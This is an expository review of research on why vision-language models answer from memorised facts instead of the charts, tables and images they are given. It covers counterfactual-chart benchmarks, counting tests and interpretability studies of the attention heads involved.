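# How multimodal models answer from prior knowledge instead of the charts and tables they are given

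## What it means to answer from memory instead of the figure

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read charts, tables and scanned pages, but the models sometimes give a plausible answer that the chart or table does not support. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (LVLMs are large vision-language models), give an example using a bubble chart of the solar system. The area of each bubble represents a planet's diameter, but the researchers swap the values for Mars and Jupiter, so Mars has a big bubble and Jupiter a small one. They then ask, "Which planet has the larger diameter?" The answer shown in the chart is Mars, but a model that relies on what it already knows about the planets answers Jupiter.

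In this example, the chart is the supplied evidence, a term that also covers a table, legend or retrieved page from which the user wants an answer. The fact that Jupiter is the bigger planet is prior knowledge, which the model learned in training and can state without the figure. Many papers call this parametric knowledge or factual priors. Lee and colleagues call it a factual override when a model gives an answer that matches the real world but contradicts the chart.

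### How a model turns a chart into words

In most vision-language models, an image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of numerical vectors, and a language model takes in those vectors together with the words of the question. The language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token given the image, the question and the answer so far. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, write the probability of a whole response R as P(R | I, Q), where I is the image and Q the question. Prior knowledge enters this expression through P itself, because what the model learned in training is stored in its parameters, the numbers that determine P. It therefore affects every token, whether or not the image already settles the answer. For example, after a question about which planet is larger, "Jupiter" is a likely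 next word even without a picture.

Most of that learning comes from text. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a well-documented family of models from 2025, was built on a language model trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). The later stages that introduced images added about 2.2 trillion tokens, some of them from text-only data (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Models also learn facts from images. The Qwen team built one training set around animals, landmarks, foods and other named things, and sampled the famous ones more heavily.

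Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, call this order late fusion. They also report that developers have recently begun to mix text and images from the start of training, which they call early fusion. Lee and colleagues note that the makers of the leading closed models do not disclose the details of their image encoders. So "a language model that got its eyes later" fits Qwen3-VL well but may not fit every model of late 2026.

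### Four possible outcomes

Lee and colleagues score an answer about a chart both on whether it matches the chart and on whether it matches the world. In their example, a bar chart shows the populations of China and South Korea, and the question is "Which country has a larger population?" China has the taller bar in the ordinary version, and South Korea has the taller bar in the altered version.

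| Outcome | Matches the chart? | Matches the world? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source ambiguity | Yes | Yes | Ordinary chart, answer "China" |
| Model failure | No | No | Ordinary chart, answer "South Korea" |
| Visual override | Yes | No | Altered chart, answer "South Korea" |
| Factual override | No | Yes | Altered chart, answer "China" |

With the ordinary chart, a model that reads the bars and a model that ignores them and recalls the fact both answer "China" and get full marks. Models can often answer from memory when a chart covers a familiar subject. In a June 2026 study, Lee and colleagues gave fifteen models the multiple-choice questions, but not the charts, from CVLAT, their test built on charts that contradict known facts. The models chose the factually correct option between 58% (Grok-4.20) and 89% (Gemini-3.1-Pro) of the time.

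A model can also answer without either reading the chart or recalling a fact. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chartographer* that it may have seen the same chart in training, or may exploit some regularity in how people phrase chart questions. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LegendBench* a shortcut that requires no knowledge of the subject. The model treats an entry's position in the legend as a sign of how high its line runs, which works whenever the designer listed the series in that order.

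Researchers tell these routes apart by using counterfactual charts, whose data they have altered so that a remembered answer is wrong. Jiang and colleagues generate ten such versions of each chart, keep the question wherever it still makes sense, and recompute the correct answer. For example, a firm's revenue might peak in the third quarter in the original chart and in the first quarter in the altered one. A model that got the original right can now answer "first", which is correct, "second", which is new but wrong, or "third", which is a stale answer, meaning one that was right before the data changed.

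A stale answer matches the old chart, but it need not match common knowledge, since the chart may describe a firm that hardly anyone has heard of. A stale answer also doesn't prove that the model answered from memory. When the new data flip the answer to a yes-or-no question, every wrong answer counts as stale, even if the model simply misread the new chart.

### Four defects of evidence

The Mars and Jupiter chart is complete and legible, and its only fault is that it contradicts known facts. The same would be true of a bar chart of mountain heights in which Kilimanjaro is taller than Everest. Questions about what such a chart shows should still be answered from the chart. If the user asks for the tallest mountain in the chart, the answer is Kilimanjaro, ideally with a note that the chart looks wrong.

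Other figures are missing a part, such as a legend entry, an axis label or a table cell. For example, a line chart of French electricity generation might have five lines and a legend that names only three of them, none of them nuclear. A user asks how much nuclear power the country produced in 2015. Answering requires legend binding, which means matching a legend entry to the line, bar or point it names, but this legend has no entry for nuclear. A model that learned in training that France gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants could still pick the top line and read a value off it. That value might be right, but the chart does not support it. The proper response is abstention, which means saying that the supplied evidence does not settle the question.

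A figure can also have all its parts and still be ambiguous. For example, a chart might show unemployment in Spain and Portugal in two blues too similar to match to the legend with confidence. The careful response is to give both candidate values or abstain. Here too, a model can rely on prior knowledge instead, assigning Spain the upper line because it associates Spain with high unemployment. In *Detecting and Understanding Ambiguity in Visualizations with Role-Playing Vision Language Model Interpretations*, Chan, Kuo and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of ambiguity, an unclear mapping between the data and the marks, from the kind they study, in which a chart supports several takeaways, such as one reader noticing growth and another noticing that growth has slowed.

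Sometimes the figure is missing altogether, as when an upload fails and the user asks what the attached chart shows for sales in 2023. *MIRAGE* (2026) introduces the term "mirage effect" for an answer that describes the missing image without any sign of doubt. Researchers look for this effect with missing-image tests, which withhold the image or replace it with a blank one.

These cases call for different behaviour, so a single score that pools them is hard to interpret. A model can still read an answer from a chart that contradicts real-world facts, but it has nothing definite to report when a legend entry is missing, two colours are indistinguishable or the upload failed. The model should also abstain when a figure contradicts itself. For example, Zhang and colleagues expect it to withhold an answer if the legend assigns red to one product and a label beside the red line names another.

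Sometimes the error is in the question. In *CHARTHAL*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) sort chart questions by their relation to the chart. One category is questions with a false premise, such as "Why did sales fall in 2021?" about a chart that shows sales rising that year. The chart is sound, and the model should reject the premise.

### Recalling, misreading and guessing

If a model answers "Jupiter" to the swapped chart, it may have recalled the fact, misread the chart (for instance, by attaching Jupiter's name to the big bubble), or guessed, since a random choice between two planets gives Jupiter half the time. Lee and colleagues stress that ordinary accuracy scores cannot distinguish a model that read the chart but gave priority to the fact from one that failed to read the chart.

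Guessing is easiest to recognise when there is no relevant fact to remember. If a chart compares sales at four shops labelled A to D, the model cannot have learned from its training text which shop sold most. If it also cannot read the bars, it can only answer from habit, such as a tendency to choose the first option. If the bars instead show one bakery's sales on each day of the week, "Saturday" would still be a guess, but one based on a general expectation that bakeries sell most on Saturdays. That expectation is prior knowledge, because the model can state it without the figure, though it supports the answer much less strongly than a remembered diameter would.

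Lee and colleagues use two controls to help tell whether a model is answering from memory. They show it the same altered charts with neutral placeholders instead of the revealing names, and they ask it the questions with no chart. If a model picks the big bubble when placeholders replace the planets' names, and answers "Jupiter" when there is no chart, then "Jupiter" on the named chart looks like recall. This isn't certain, because a model that can read the placeholder chart may still have read the named one differently.

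Misreading covers several different mistakes. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model can fail to read the legend, read it correctly but match an entry to the wrong line, or match it correctly but make an error in the comparison or arithmetic. Any of these can produce the same wrong number.

Recall can fail as well. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models, including Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on images of people, landmarks, paintings, animals and plants rather than charts. They first checked whether the model recognised the subject of the picture. When it did but still answered wrongly, they repeated the question with the subject's name in it, for instance replacing "this actor" with "Tom Cruise" in a question about his year of birth. They classed the fact as known but not recalled from the picture if the model now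 answered correctly, and as unknown if it failed again. They warn that these labels describe behaviour under a particular test and do not establish a cause, or even that each error has only one. The same warning applies to charts. The recall problem probably applies less, because charts tend to label what they show, so a model can read the name "Jupiter" without having to recognise the planet.

### When a true answer is still a failure

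Researchers call output without proper support "hallucination." *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness hallucination, where the text conflicts with the image, from factuality hallucination, where it conflicts with established knowledge of the world. The answer "Jupiter" is a faithfulness hallucination because it conflicts with the image, even though it is factually correct.

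People seem to take a question that comes with a chart as a question about the chart. Lee and colleagues gave their altered charts to thirty people without telling them about the alterations, and all thirty mostly followed the chart. There is still some case for counting "Jupiter" as correct, because the question asked which planet has the larger diameter and did not say "in this chart". A person who knows some astronomy might well reply that the chart shows Mars as larger but that Jupiter really is. Nobody would call that reply a failure, but a multiple-choice test does not allow it.

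The case is clearer when the user asks outright what the figure shows. An editor checking a draft report wants to know whether its charts contain errors, and a model that answers from memory will miss them. An analyst who asks for this year's number from a new table may get last year's, which was current when the training data was collected. In both cases, the harm comes from the model presenting a remembered fact as if it had read it from the page, which gives the user no reason to check.

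It is even harder to tell where an answer came from when the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools such as web search. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, point out that an error at an early step can carry through to later ones. An agent trace records the agent's written reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. The trace may help locate the error, but *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) describes agents that run many searches and then answer from prior knowledge anyway.

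### Three explanations

Researchers disagree about why a model answers from memory when it has a figure in front of it, and their explanations are compatible. One is that prior knowledge overrides what the model sees, even when it has read the figure correctly. Another is that the model misreads the figure and fills the gaps with prior knowledge. A third is that training rewards answering, so the model gives a plausible answer when it should say that the figure does not settle the question. Hong and Quan draw a similar division for blank images: the model may fail to register that the image is blank, may register it with little effect on the answer, or may register it and shift its probabilities but still commit to an invented answer.

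## The view that prior knowledge overrides what the model sees

On this view, a model can take in a picture correctly and still give the familiar answer, because training made that answer so likely. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, trace the problem to the training data. The language model inside a vision-language model has processed far more text than paired images and text, so they expect it to rely heavily on what it already knows when it answers questions about a picture. Qwen3-VL, for example, learned mostly from text. Text also teaches a model how things look. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* that language models learn from text alone that the US flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes.

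If this view is right, a model's mistakes about an unusual picture should mostly match what is usually true of the subject, and the model should make fewer mistakes when it can't recognize the subject. The network should also encode the correct visual information even while the model gives the wrong answer.

### From yes-or-no questions to counting

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for such mistakes early on with *HallusionBench*, a set of 1,129 questions about 346 figures, including charts, tables and maps. They edited some of the figures. The questions take a yes or no answer, and pairing true and falsified versions of an item tests whether a model answers consistently, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for these models. One question asks whether China won the most gold medals at the 2008 Beijing Olympics. China did, so a model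 can say "yes" without looking at a medal chart, but it will be wrong if someone has edited the chart to put another country first. The best score Vo, Nguyen and colleagues list for the test is 31.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-4V.

They also object that the question in yes-or-no tests of this kind often contains the expected claim. If a picture shows a cat smaller than a mouse and the question is "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?", the wording already suggests the wrong answer. A mistake could then come from the wording rather than from anything the model recalled on seeing the picture.

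Their test, VLMBias, consists of neutral counting questions about 1,392 images. Gemini-2.0 Flash drew 91 animals with one extra leg, such as a five-legged puma. Image generators altered the logos of three car makers and two shoe brands, for instance by giving Adidas shoes a fourth stripe. The researchers used code to make national flags with one star or stripe added or removed, chessboards with a piece missing or replaced, and game boards with a row or column added or removed. They also included optical illusions redrawn so that the well-known answer is wrong, and grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell breaks the pattern. People checked every image and rejected the doubtful ones.

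The five models they tested all date from the first half of 2025: Gemini-2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On ordinary images of the familiar subjects, all five named the subject and gave the right count every time. On the altered images, they did far worse:

| Subject | What changed | Correct answers | Usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
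| Logos | Stripes, points, circles or curves | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | Famous answer no longer true | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Invented grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Average | | 17.1% | 75.7% |

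(The row for illusions also counts the original versions. On the altered ones alone, the models were right 24% of the time.)

Mistakes this concentrated look like recall, but oversight could produce some of them, since a model that misses the puma's fifth leg will also answer four. Visibility seems to matter a little. The models did worse on birds' legs than on mammals', and much worse on car logos (0.4%) than on shoe logos (17.6%), and Vo, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that thin legs and small logos are harder to make out. But oversight is a poor explanation for the mistakes on chessboards with a missing piece, because overlooking one of the 31 pieces would give a count of 30, not the usual 32.

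### Hiding what the subject is

The researchers then removed the background from the altered images, leaving, for example, the stripes of the logo without the shoe. Average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. The override view predicts this, since a model that doesn't recognise an Adidas shoe is less likely to answer three.

But usual answers fell by about 41 percentage points, while correct answers rose by only 21. Answers that were neither usual nor correct grew from 7% to 27% of the total. The models still miscounted often with much of the familiar context gone, which suggests that prior knowledge had been hiding weak counting as well as causing errors when the models could count correctly. Some of the gain in correct answers may also come from a clearer view, because the animal images were cropped, although Vo, Nguyen and colleagues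 found that image resolution made little difference.

They also tried the reverse, printing the subject's name on the altered image, such as "Adidas" above the four-striped logo. Accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points. The effect is small, but this experiment is the most similar to reading a chart, where a title or label nearly always names the subject.

The results on the invented grids show that the usual-answer rate does not measure only reliance on prior knowledge. The researchers had just made up these grids, so no model could have learned from its training data how many dots belong in a particular cell. Even so, 43% of answers gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested. Models can therefore favour an expected answer that comes from the image itself, and a chart with one outlier in a smooth series could cause the same mistake.

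Later tests find the same pattern in newer models, with large differences between tasks. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues report similarly poor results for GPT-5 and Grok-4. *CounterCount* (May 2026) tested sixteen models on counting a subject's parts. They averaged 91.6% on ordinary images and 49.5% on altered ones, and most of their wrong answers gave the usual count. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026) tested three models on altered images from five areas. GPT-5 gave the usual but wrong answer to 84.5% of the counting questions and 14.5% of the questions about industrial images. The same contrast appeared in Claude Sonnet 4 (73.7% and 32.3%) and Qwen3-VL-8B (83.2% and 48.1%). All of these models are older than the leading models of December 2026.

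*Seeing is Believing* (October 2026) criticises tests of this kind for assuming that every model has the same prior knowledge and for scoring only accuracy. The criticism applies less to VLMBias than to most, because the researchers first checked that each model knew the ordinary counts and then reported how often it fell back on them.

### Is the right answer inside the network?

When a model gives four as the number of legs on a five-legged puma, its image encoder may have lost the fifth leg, or the model may have kept the information and failed to use it. Li and colleagues call the first a perception failure and the second a utilization failure, and argue that researchers are too quick to blame perception.

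Vo, Nguyen and colleagues had already tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal numbers to see whether a given fact can be read from them. On the leg-counting images, a probe on the vision encoders' output was right 95% of the time, while the full models were almost always wrong.

Li and colleagues showed the altered animals from VLMBias to three small open models, Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3.5-4B, and saved the vectors at the image's positions after the last layer of each language model. They then had an image generator redraw each animal from those vectors alone. They had trained the generator and the network connecting it to each model only on real-world images, so the generator had not learned to draw extra legs. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 93% to 98% of cases. The three models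 scored close to zero when asked about the same animals.

This is strong evidence that information about the extra leg survives through the whole network, but it doesn't show that the model could have counted the leg. Li and colleagues trained a separate network to extract this information, and the model may have no comparable way of moving it to the position where it writes the answer. They leave this open, writing that the model "cannot or does not use it". They also limit their claim to coarse properties such as colour, size and number, and accept earlier findings that image encoders lose fine textures and small objects. Many charts depend on such details, like a thin line, a small marker or a tick label.

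Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, reach a similar conclusion with colours. They showed pictures such as a blue banana to ten open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and asked about the colour. They measured how far a model's internal state for the blue banana was from its state for a yellow one. In most of the models, the distance was about the same whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". Linear probes also recovered the colour from early layers about equally well in both cases.

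They add that the final gap between the scores for "blue" and "yellow" predicts success far better than the strength of the early colour signal does (correlations of 0.85 and 0.20). The 0.85 correlation is less informative than it looks, and weaker evidence than the probes, because the model's answer is more or less whichever colour has the higher final score.

None of this shows directly that prior knowledge overrode what the model saw. To show that, researchers need to vary the strength of the prior while keeping the picture the same. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (September 2026) comes closest. It first checks, with several questions, that a model has recognised the relevant visual evidence. Even in cases where every check was answered correctly, all five models did worse on the final question when the text strongly favoured one answer. The study then rewords the text so that it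 mentions the same visual details but makes the familiar answer less likely. This could change the model's final answer without changing its answers to the checks. The study built 100 such pairs for each model and describes them as hard to construct, so they show that override happens but not how common it is.

*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026), from August 2026, offers a weaker argument. It has three models from 2025 answer the same question repeatedly. If *p* of *n* answers are the familiar one, the chance that *k* answers drawn from them are all familiar is

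$$\binom{p}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Generating eight answers instead of one lowered this figure by 14 to 18 points and raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 points. The study concludes that the models had perceived the evidence but language priors suppressed it. However, a model that hadn't perceived the evidence, and whose guesses sometimes varied, would also be more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts than in one.

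### Finding the parts of the network that favour memory or sight

Other researchers have looked for the components that determine whether the answer follows the image or prior knowledge. A vision-language model represents each token, whether a piece of text or a patch of the image, as a vector that is updated by a stack of layers. Part of each update comes from attention heads. An attention head is a small component that computes a weight for each token so far, mixes information from those tokens according to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's vector. This is how information from the image reaches the point where the model generates its answer. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an open model used in several of these studies, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads.

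In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) started with pictures of absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had GPT-4o write an unfinished sentence for each, such as "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" became the most likely word at 26%. Across 436 such examples with pictures, LLaVA-NeXT-7B still favored the word from prior knowledge over the one shown only 27% of the time, and Gemma3-12B did so 24% of the time.

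Ortu and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to find the heads responsible. At the end of its last layer, a model converts its vector into a score, or logit, for every word it could write next. The logit lens applies the same conversion early, to the output of a single head, to show which word that head scores highest. They recorded how often each head scored "moon" above "sun" (or the equivalent pair), then picked the 20 heads that most often scored the remembered word higher and the 20 that most often scored the seen word higher. The heads that scored the seen word higher placed 61% of their attention on the image, compared with 29% for the other group.

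They then weakened the first group's attention to the image and strengthened the second group's attention to the text, which raised the rate at which LLaVA-NeXT-7B preferred the remembered word from 27% to 74%. The opposite adjustment lowered it to 16%. Adjusting 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect. Weakening the image-focused heads left accuracy unchanged on a standard test of yes-or-no questions about pictures, so these heads seem to matter mainly when the picture conflicts with the model's prior knowledge.

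In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) asked whether such heads are necessary. They tested five small open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B, on images of recoloured objects that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) had made for *Pixels Versus Priors*. For example, they showed the models a blue strawberry and asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour a strawberry usually is. The picture is the same in both cases, so only the question determines whether the right answer is "blue" or "red".

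They first ran the model on both questions and saved the output of every head. They then ran the "usually" question again, replacing the output of one head with what it had produced for the other question. To measure the effect, they used the difference *D* between the scores for "red" and "blue":

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{after the swap}} - D_{\text{usually}}}{D_{\text{this one}} - D_{\text{usually}}}$$

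Suppose *D* is 4 for the "usually" question and −4 for the question about this strawberry. If swapping one head lowers *D* from 4 to 2, then *R* is −2 divided by −8, or 0.25, so this head accounts for a quarter of the difference. The researchers also made the swap in the other direction. Most heads scored near zero in both directions, and only 2.5% to 4.8% stood out, mostly in the second half of the network.

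Lietzow and colleagues then ablated the standout heads that promoted the right source, setting all their outputs to zero at once to see what changed. When asked for the usual colour, the models now switched from the remembered colour to the one in the picture in 68% to 96% of cases. They changed their answer in only 0.8% to 7.5% of cases when the question was about the strawberry in the picture. The researchers conclude that these models answer from the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory.

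The contrast is less sharp in their other tests. When they chose the heads by changing the picture instead of the question, ablating them changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about what was in the picture. When they used absurd scenes instead of colours, ablation changed 38% to 59% of the answers from memory and 4% to 14% of the answers from the picture, based on only 17 to 33 examples per model.

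Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that swapping information at the last position in the input changed almost nothing. Their finding need not conflict with these results, because the two teams made different swaps. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues swapped between pictures, and most of the information about colour sits at the image's own positions. When they replaced the vectors at every position with those from an ordinary picture, 60% to 84% of answers changed from the seen colour to the usual one. This is to be expected, since replacing every vector amounts to showing the model the ordinary picture, such as a yellow banana. Lietzow and colleagues kept the picture and swapped the question, and the last position is a natural place for the question to have its effect.

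### Why these heads do not yet explain "Jupiter"

The experiments by Lietzow and colleagues don't establish that the same heads make a model answer "Jupiter" when the chart shows Mars as the larger planet. That model relies on prior knowledge when it should use the image, and the conflict they study involves the opposite mistake. Their question is about strawberries in general, so "red" is correct even when the strawberry in the image is blue. The models often got this wrong. They were right only 18% to 56% of the time when asked for the usual colour of a recoloured object, compared with at least 86% when asked about the colour in front of them.

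Lietzow and colleagues also kept only the examples where a model answered both questions correctly. That makes sense for their purpose, but it leaves out every case where a model was asked about the picture and answered from memory. A more direct test would take those cases, switch off the same heads, and check whether the model then gives the answer in the picture.

Models usually answer questions about colour from the picture, as expected if sight is their default. In the study by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, the colour in the picture prevailed in 58% of cases for InternVL2-8B, the weakest of the ten models, and in 96% for the two best. *Insight Over Sight* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on questions about scenes that contradict common sense and found over-reliance on stored knowledge in about 20% of the questions. Prior knowledge overrides the image much more often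 in counting, where the usual answer made up three-quarters of all answers in VLMBias.

Li and colleagues found this split within individual models. They told six open models either to consider only the image or to ignore it, using pictures that contradict common knowledge. Without extra training, the models tended to follow the picture on colour and size, and prior knowledge on number, weight, and time and place. They sometimes followed the picture even when told to ignore it. A model favoured the right answer under both instructions for the same picture only 14.7% of the time.

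A likely reason for the split is that colour is visible at a glance, whereas counting requires a model to find each item and keep track of the total. If so, prior knowledge overrides the picture mainly when the visual evidence is hard to extract. Li and colleagues also found a result consistent with this when they gave the models the same contradictory facts as written sentences instead of pictures. When told to follow the evidence, the models did so 74% of the time for sentences and 46% for pictures. When told to ignore it, they did about equally well with both (69.5% and 68.9%). The prior knowledge was the same in each case, so its strength alone can't explain why the models followed pictures so much less often. Li and colleagues caution that a sentence states the fact outright, which makes it easier to follow.

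The effect of model size is also unclear. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues found that larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL relied more on usual answers, which fits the idea that the more knowledge a model has, the more that knowledge overrides the image. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found the reverse for colour. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL followed the picture in 75% of cases, and the 72-billion-parameter version did so in 96%.

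### Diagrams and charts

Almost all of this evidence comes from photographs, logos and drawings. In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied diagrams, including bar charts and line graphs. They collected 7,500 diagrams from Wikipedia, choosing ones that were probably in the models' training data. They tested fifteen open models, including versions of Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision and Gemma 3, on 1,500 of these diagrams.

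Chi and colleagues tested for memorised images by redrawing each diagram's content as a plain graph of labelled links. A model that reads diagrams should do at least as well on the plain version, but the models scored about 2 points higher on the originals. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign of slight memorisation, though the gap could also arise because such graphs are an unfamiliar format.

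Chi and colleagues looked for recalled knowledge by comparing types of question. The models scored 81% when they had to identify something in the diagram and 86% to 88% when they had to understand relations, connect the diagram to wider knowledge or reason about it. Identification is the simplest of these tasks, so the researchers infer that the models did better on the others by using remembered facts, and they put the effect at about 5%. In one example, Llama 3.2 Vision 90B called a scatter plot a line graph but then described its trends correctly.

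The estimate is rough. Identification questions can require closer looking, such as matching a colour to a television channel. They were also about 2 points harder even when the models received the content as sentences instead of images, so part of the gap comes from the questions themselves. A bias in the opposite direction may be larger, because Chi and colleagues had removed questions that could be answered without the diagram, and recall helps most on those.

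The largest effect, about 15%, appeared when Chi and colleagues replaced the diagram with a blank image. Models still picked the right one of four options more often than chance, apparently by using hints in the wording rather than factual knowledge. One question asked which colour stood for the channel ITV4 in a graph of television viewing. Llama 3.2 Vision 90B detected that the key was missing, inferred that ITV4 probably had a distinctive colour, and chose teal, which happened to be correct.

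These diagrams are also accurate, so remembered facts don't contradict them. Testing for override requires altered charts, like those in Lee and colleagues' CVLAT and in *Chartographer*. Override may be stronger or weaker with such charts than with photographs. A chart's labels make the familiar fact easier to recall, which could strengthen override. But many charts also print their values as text, and if models follow printed numbers as readily as they follow written sentences, those values may be harder to override than a fifth leg in a picture of a puma.

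## The view that models misread figures and fill the gaps

A chart's labels are text, but much of its data is in the heights of bars, the positions of points and the paths of lines. On this view, the problem starts when a model fails to read those marks. A model that can't judge a bar's height still has to answer, so it uses prior knowledge to supply what it couldn't read. Li and colleagues call this a perception failure.

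If models use prior knowledge only to fill gaps in what they read from a figure, they should give fewer familiar but wrong answers as their reading improves. They should also make many mistakes with charts on subjects they know nothing about. Better reading should make little difference if prior knowledge overrides accurate readings.

### Why a poor reader should rely on what it knows

An invented example shows why filling gaps can be sensible. Before looking at the chart of Mars and Jupiter, a model puts the odds that Jupiter is the larger planet at 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. It then reads the chart as showing Mars as larger, and such readings are right 90% of the time. Assume for now that the chart is accurate. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the prior odds by the probability of this reading if Jupiter is larger, divided by its probability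 if Mars is:

$$\frac{19}{1} \times \frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx 2.1$$

Odds of 2.1 to 1 mean that Jupiter is still 68% likely, so the model should answer "Jupiter" even though it read "Mars". If its readings are right 99% of the time, the odds fall to 19 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.19, and Jupiter is only 16% likely. The best answer switches to Mars once the readings are right more than 95% of the time.

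A stronger prior raises that threshold. If the prior odds favor Jupiter by 999 to 1, Jupiter is still 91% likely after a 99% reliable reading contradicts it. The same calculation can therefore lead a model to override a good reading or fill in for a bad one, depending on the strength of the prior and the reliability of the reading.

This reasoning doesn't justify the answer when the question is about the chart. The odds of 19 to 1 are about the planets, and they apply to the chart only if it is accurate, which may be what the user wants to check. Suppose 5 charts in 100 contradict the facts. A model that always gives the familiar answer gets 95 right, while one that trusts its readings, which are 90% accurate, gets about 90 right. But the first model gets all five contradictory charts wrong, while the second would get four or five of them right. Answering "Jupiter" also hides that the model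 read "Mars". A better reply would be that the chart seems to show Mars as larger, but that the model may have misread it.

Some models do weigh evidence in roughly this way. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small open models an image and a passage of text that supported different answers. For example, the image showed a blue sky and the passage described a grey one. They blurred the image or replaced words in the passage with random ones, and measured how far each model favoured the passage's answer. They then tried to predict this preference with a simple rule:

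$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V$$

Here *s* is the logarithm of the odds for the passage's answer, and π₀ is that logarithm when the model sees only the question. *e*<sub>T</sub> and *e*<sub>V</sub> measure how far the passage and the image each shift the odds on their own, and the two β values are weights fitted to each model and dataset. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, as in the Jupiter example.

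The researchers fitted the weights on cases where they had degraded at most one source and tested the rule on cases where they had degraded both. The rule explained 80% to 86% of the variation in which source the model preferred for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, and 69% for Gemma3-4B. A rule in which the model follows whichever source it is more confident in did much worse. On scanned documents, where the answer often depends on small print, even a mild blur moved Qwen3.5-4B from the answer in the image to the one in the passage.

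This supports the idea that a model relies less on an image it can't read well. It is weaker evidence about prior knowledge, because the image competed with a passage given to the model rather than with a remembered fact. Barua and colleagues measured the models' priors but did not vary them, and they suggest testing the rule on images that contradict what a model knows.

### How badly models read charts

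Models still read difficult charts poorly. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 questions from professionals about charts such as survival curves, contour maps and wind roses. In July 2026, the best of 30 model configurations, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort, answered 45% correctly. Leading models at the time scored 80% to 90% on several older chart tests. The gap is partly because the researchers kept only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong.

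Models often chose the right curve and formula but misjudged a value, for instance by reading a peak two gridlines too low. On one flow diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector and missed the three thinner ones beside it. Longer reasoning often didn't help, because the model reasoned from a misread value without rechecking it against the chart.

Some errors come from faulty reasoning rather than misreading. *DataVista* (2026) sorted 120 wrong answers by Gemini-3.1-Pro to questions about videos that present data in charts. It attributed 47.5% to perception and 42.5% to reasoning. Most of the reasoning errors involved judging whether the evidence supported a claim, and hardly any were arithmetic mistakes.

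Another way to test whether a model struggles with reading a chart or reasoning about it is to give it the visual facts. *CURV* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly answered 43% of 60 questions about scientific charts when asked for the answer alone. Accuracy rose to 53% when it reasoned before answering, to 62% when people wrote out the relevant visual facts for it, and to 87% with both. The sample is small, but GPT-4o evidently needed help with reading as well as reasoning.

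Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, used scatter plots of coloured shapes at random positions, which left models almost no prior knowledge to draw on. All three open models they tested, LLaMA-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B, counted a single point correctly every time and never counted sixteen correctly. LLaMA-3.2's accuracy at listing coordinates fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on crowded ones. Supplying the correct coordinates substantially improved the answers of LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision. The answers of InternVL3, which already listed coordinates accurately, changed little.

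Linear probes recovered every point's position from all three vision encoders with 100% accuracy. They were less accurate on the language models' layers, and accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main loss of information occurs between the vision encoder and the language model. This could also explain how a model can represent a five-legged puma's extra leg internally but fail to count it.

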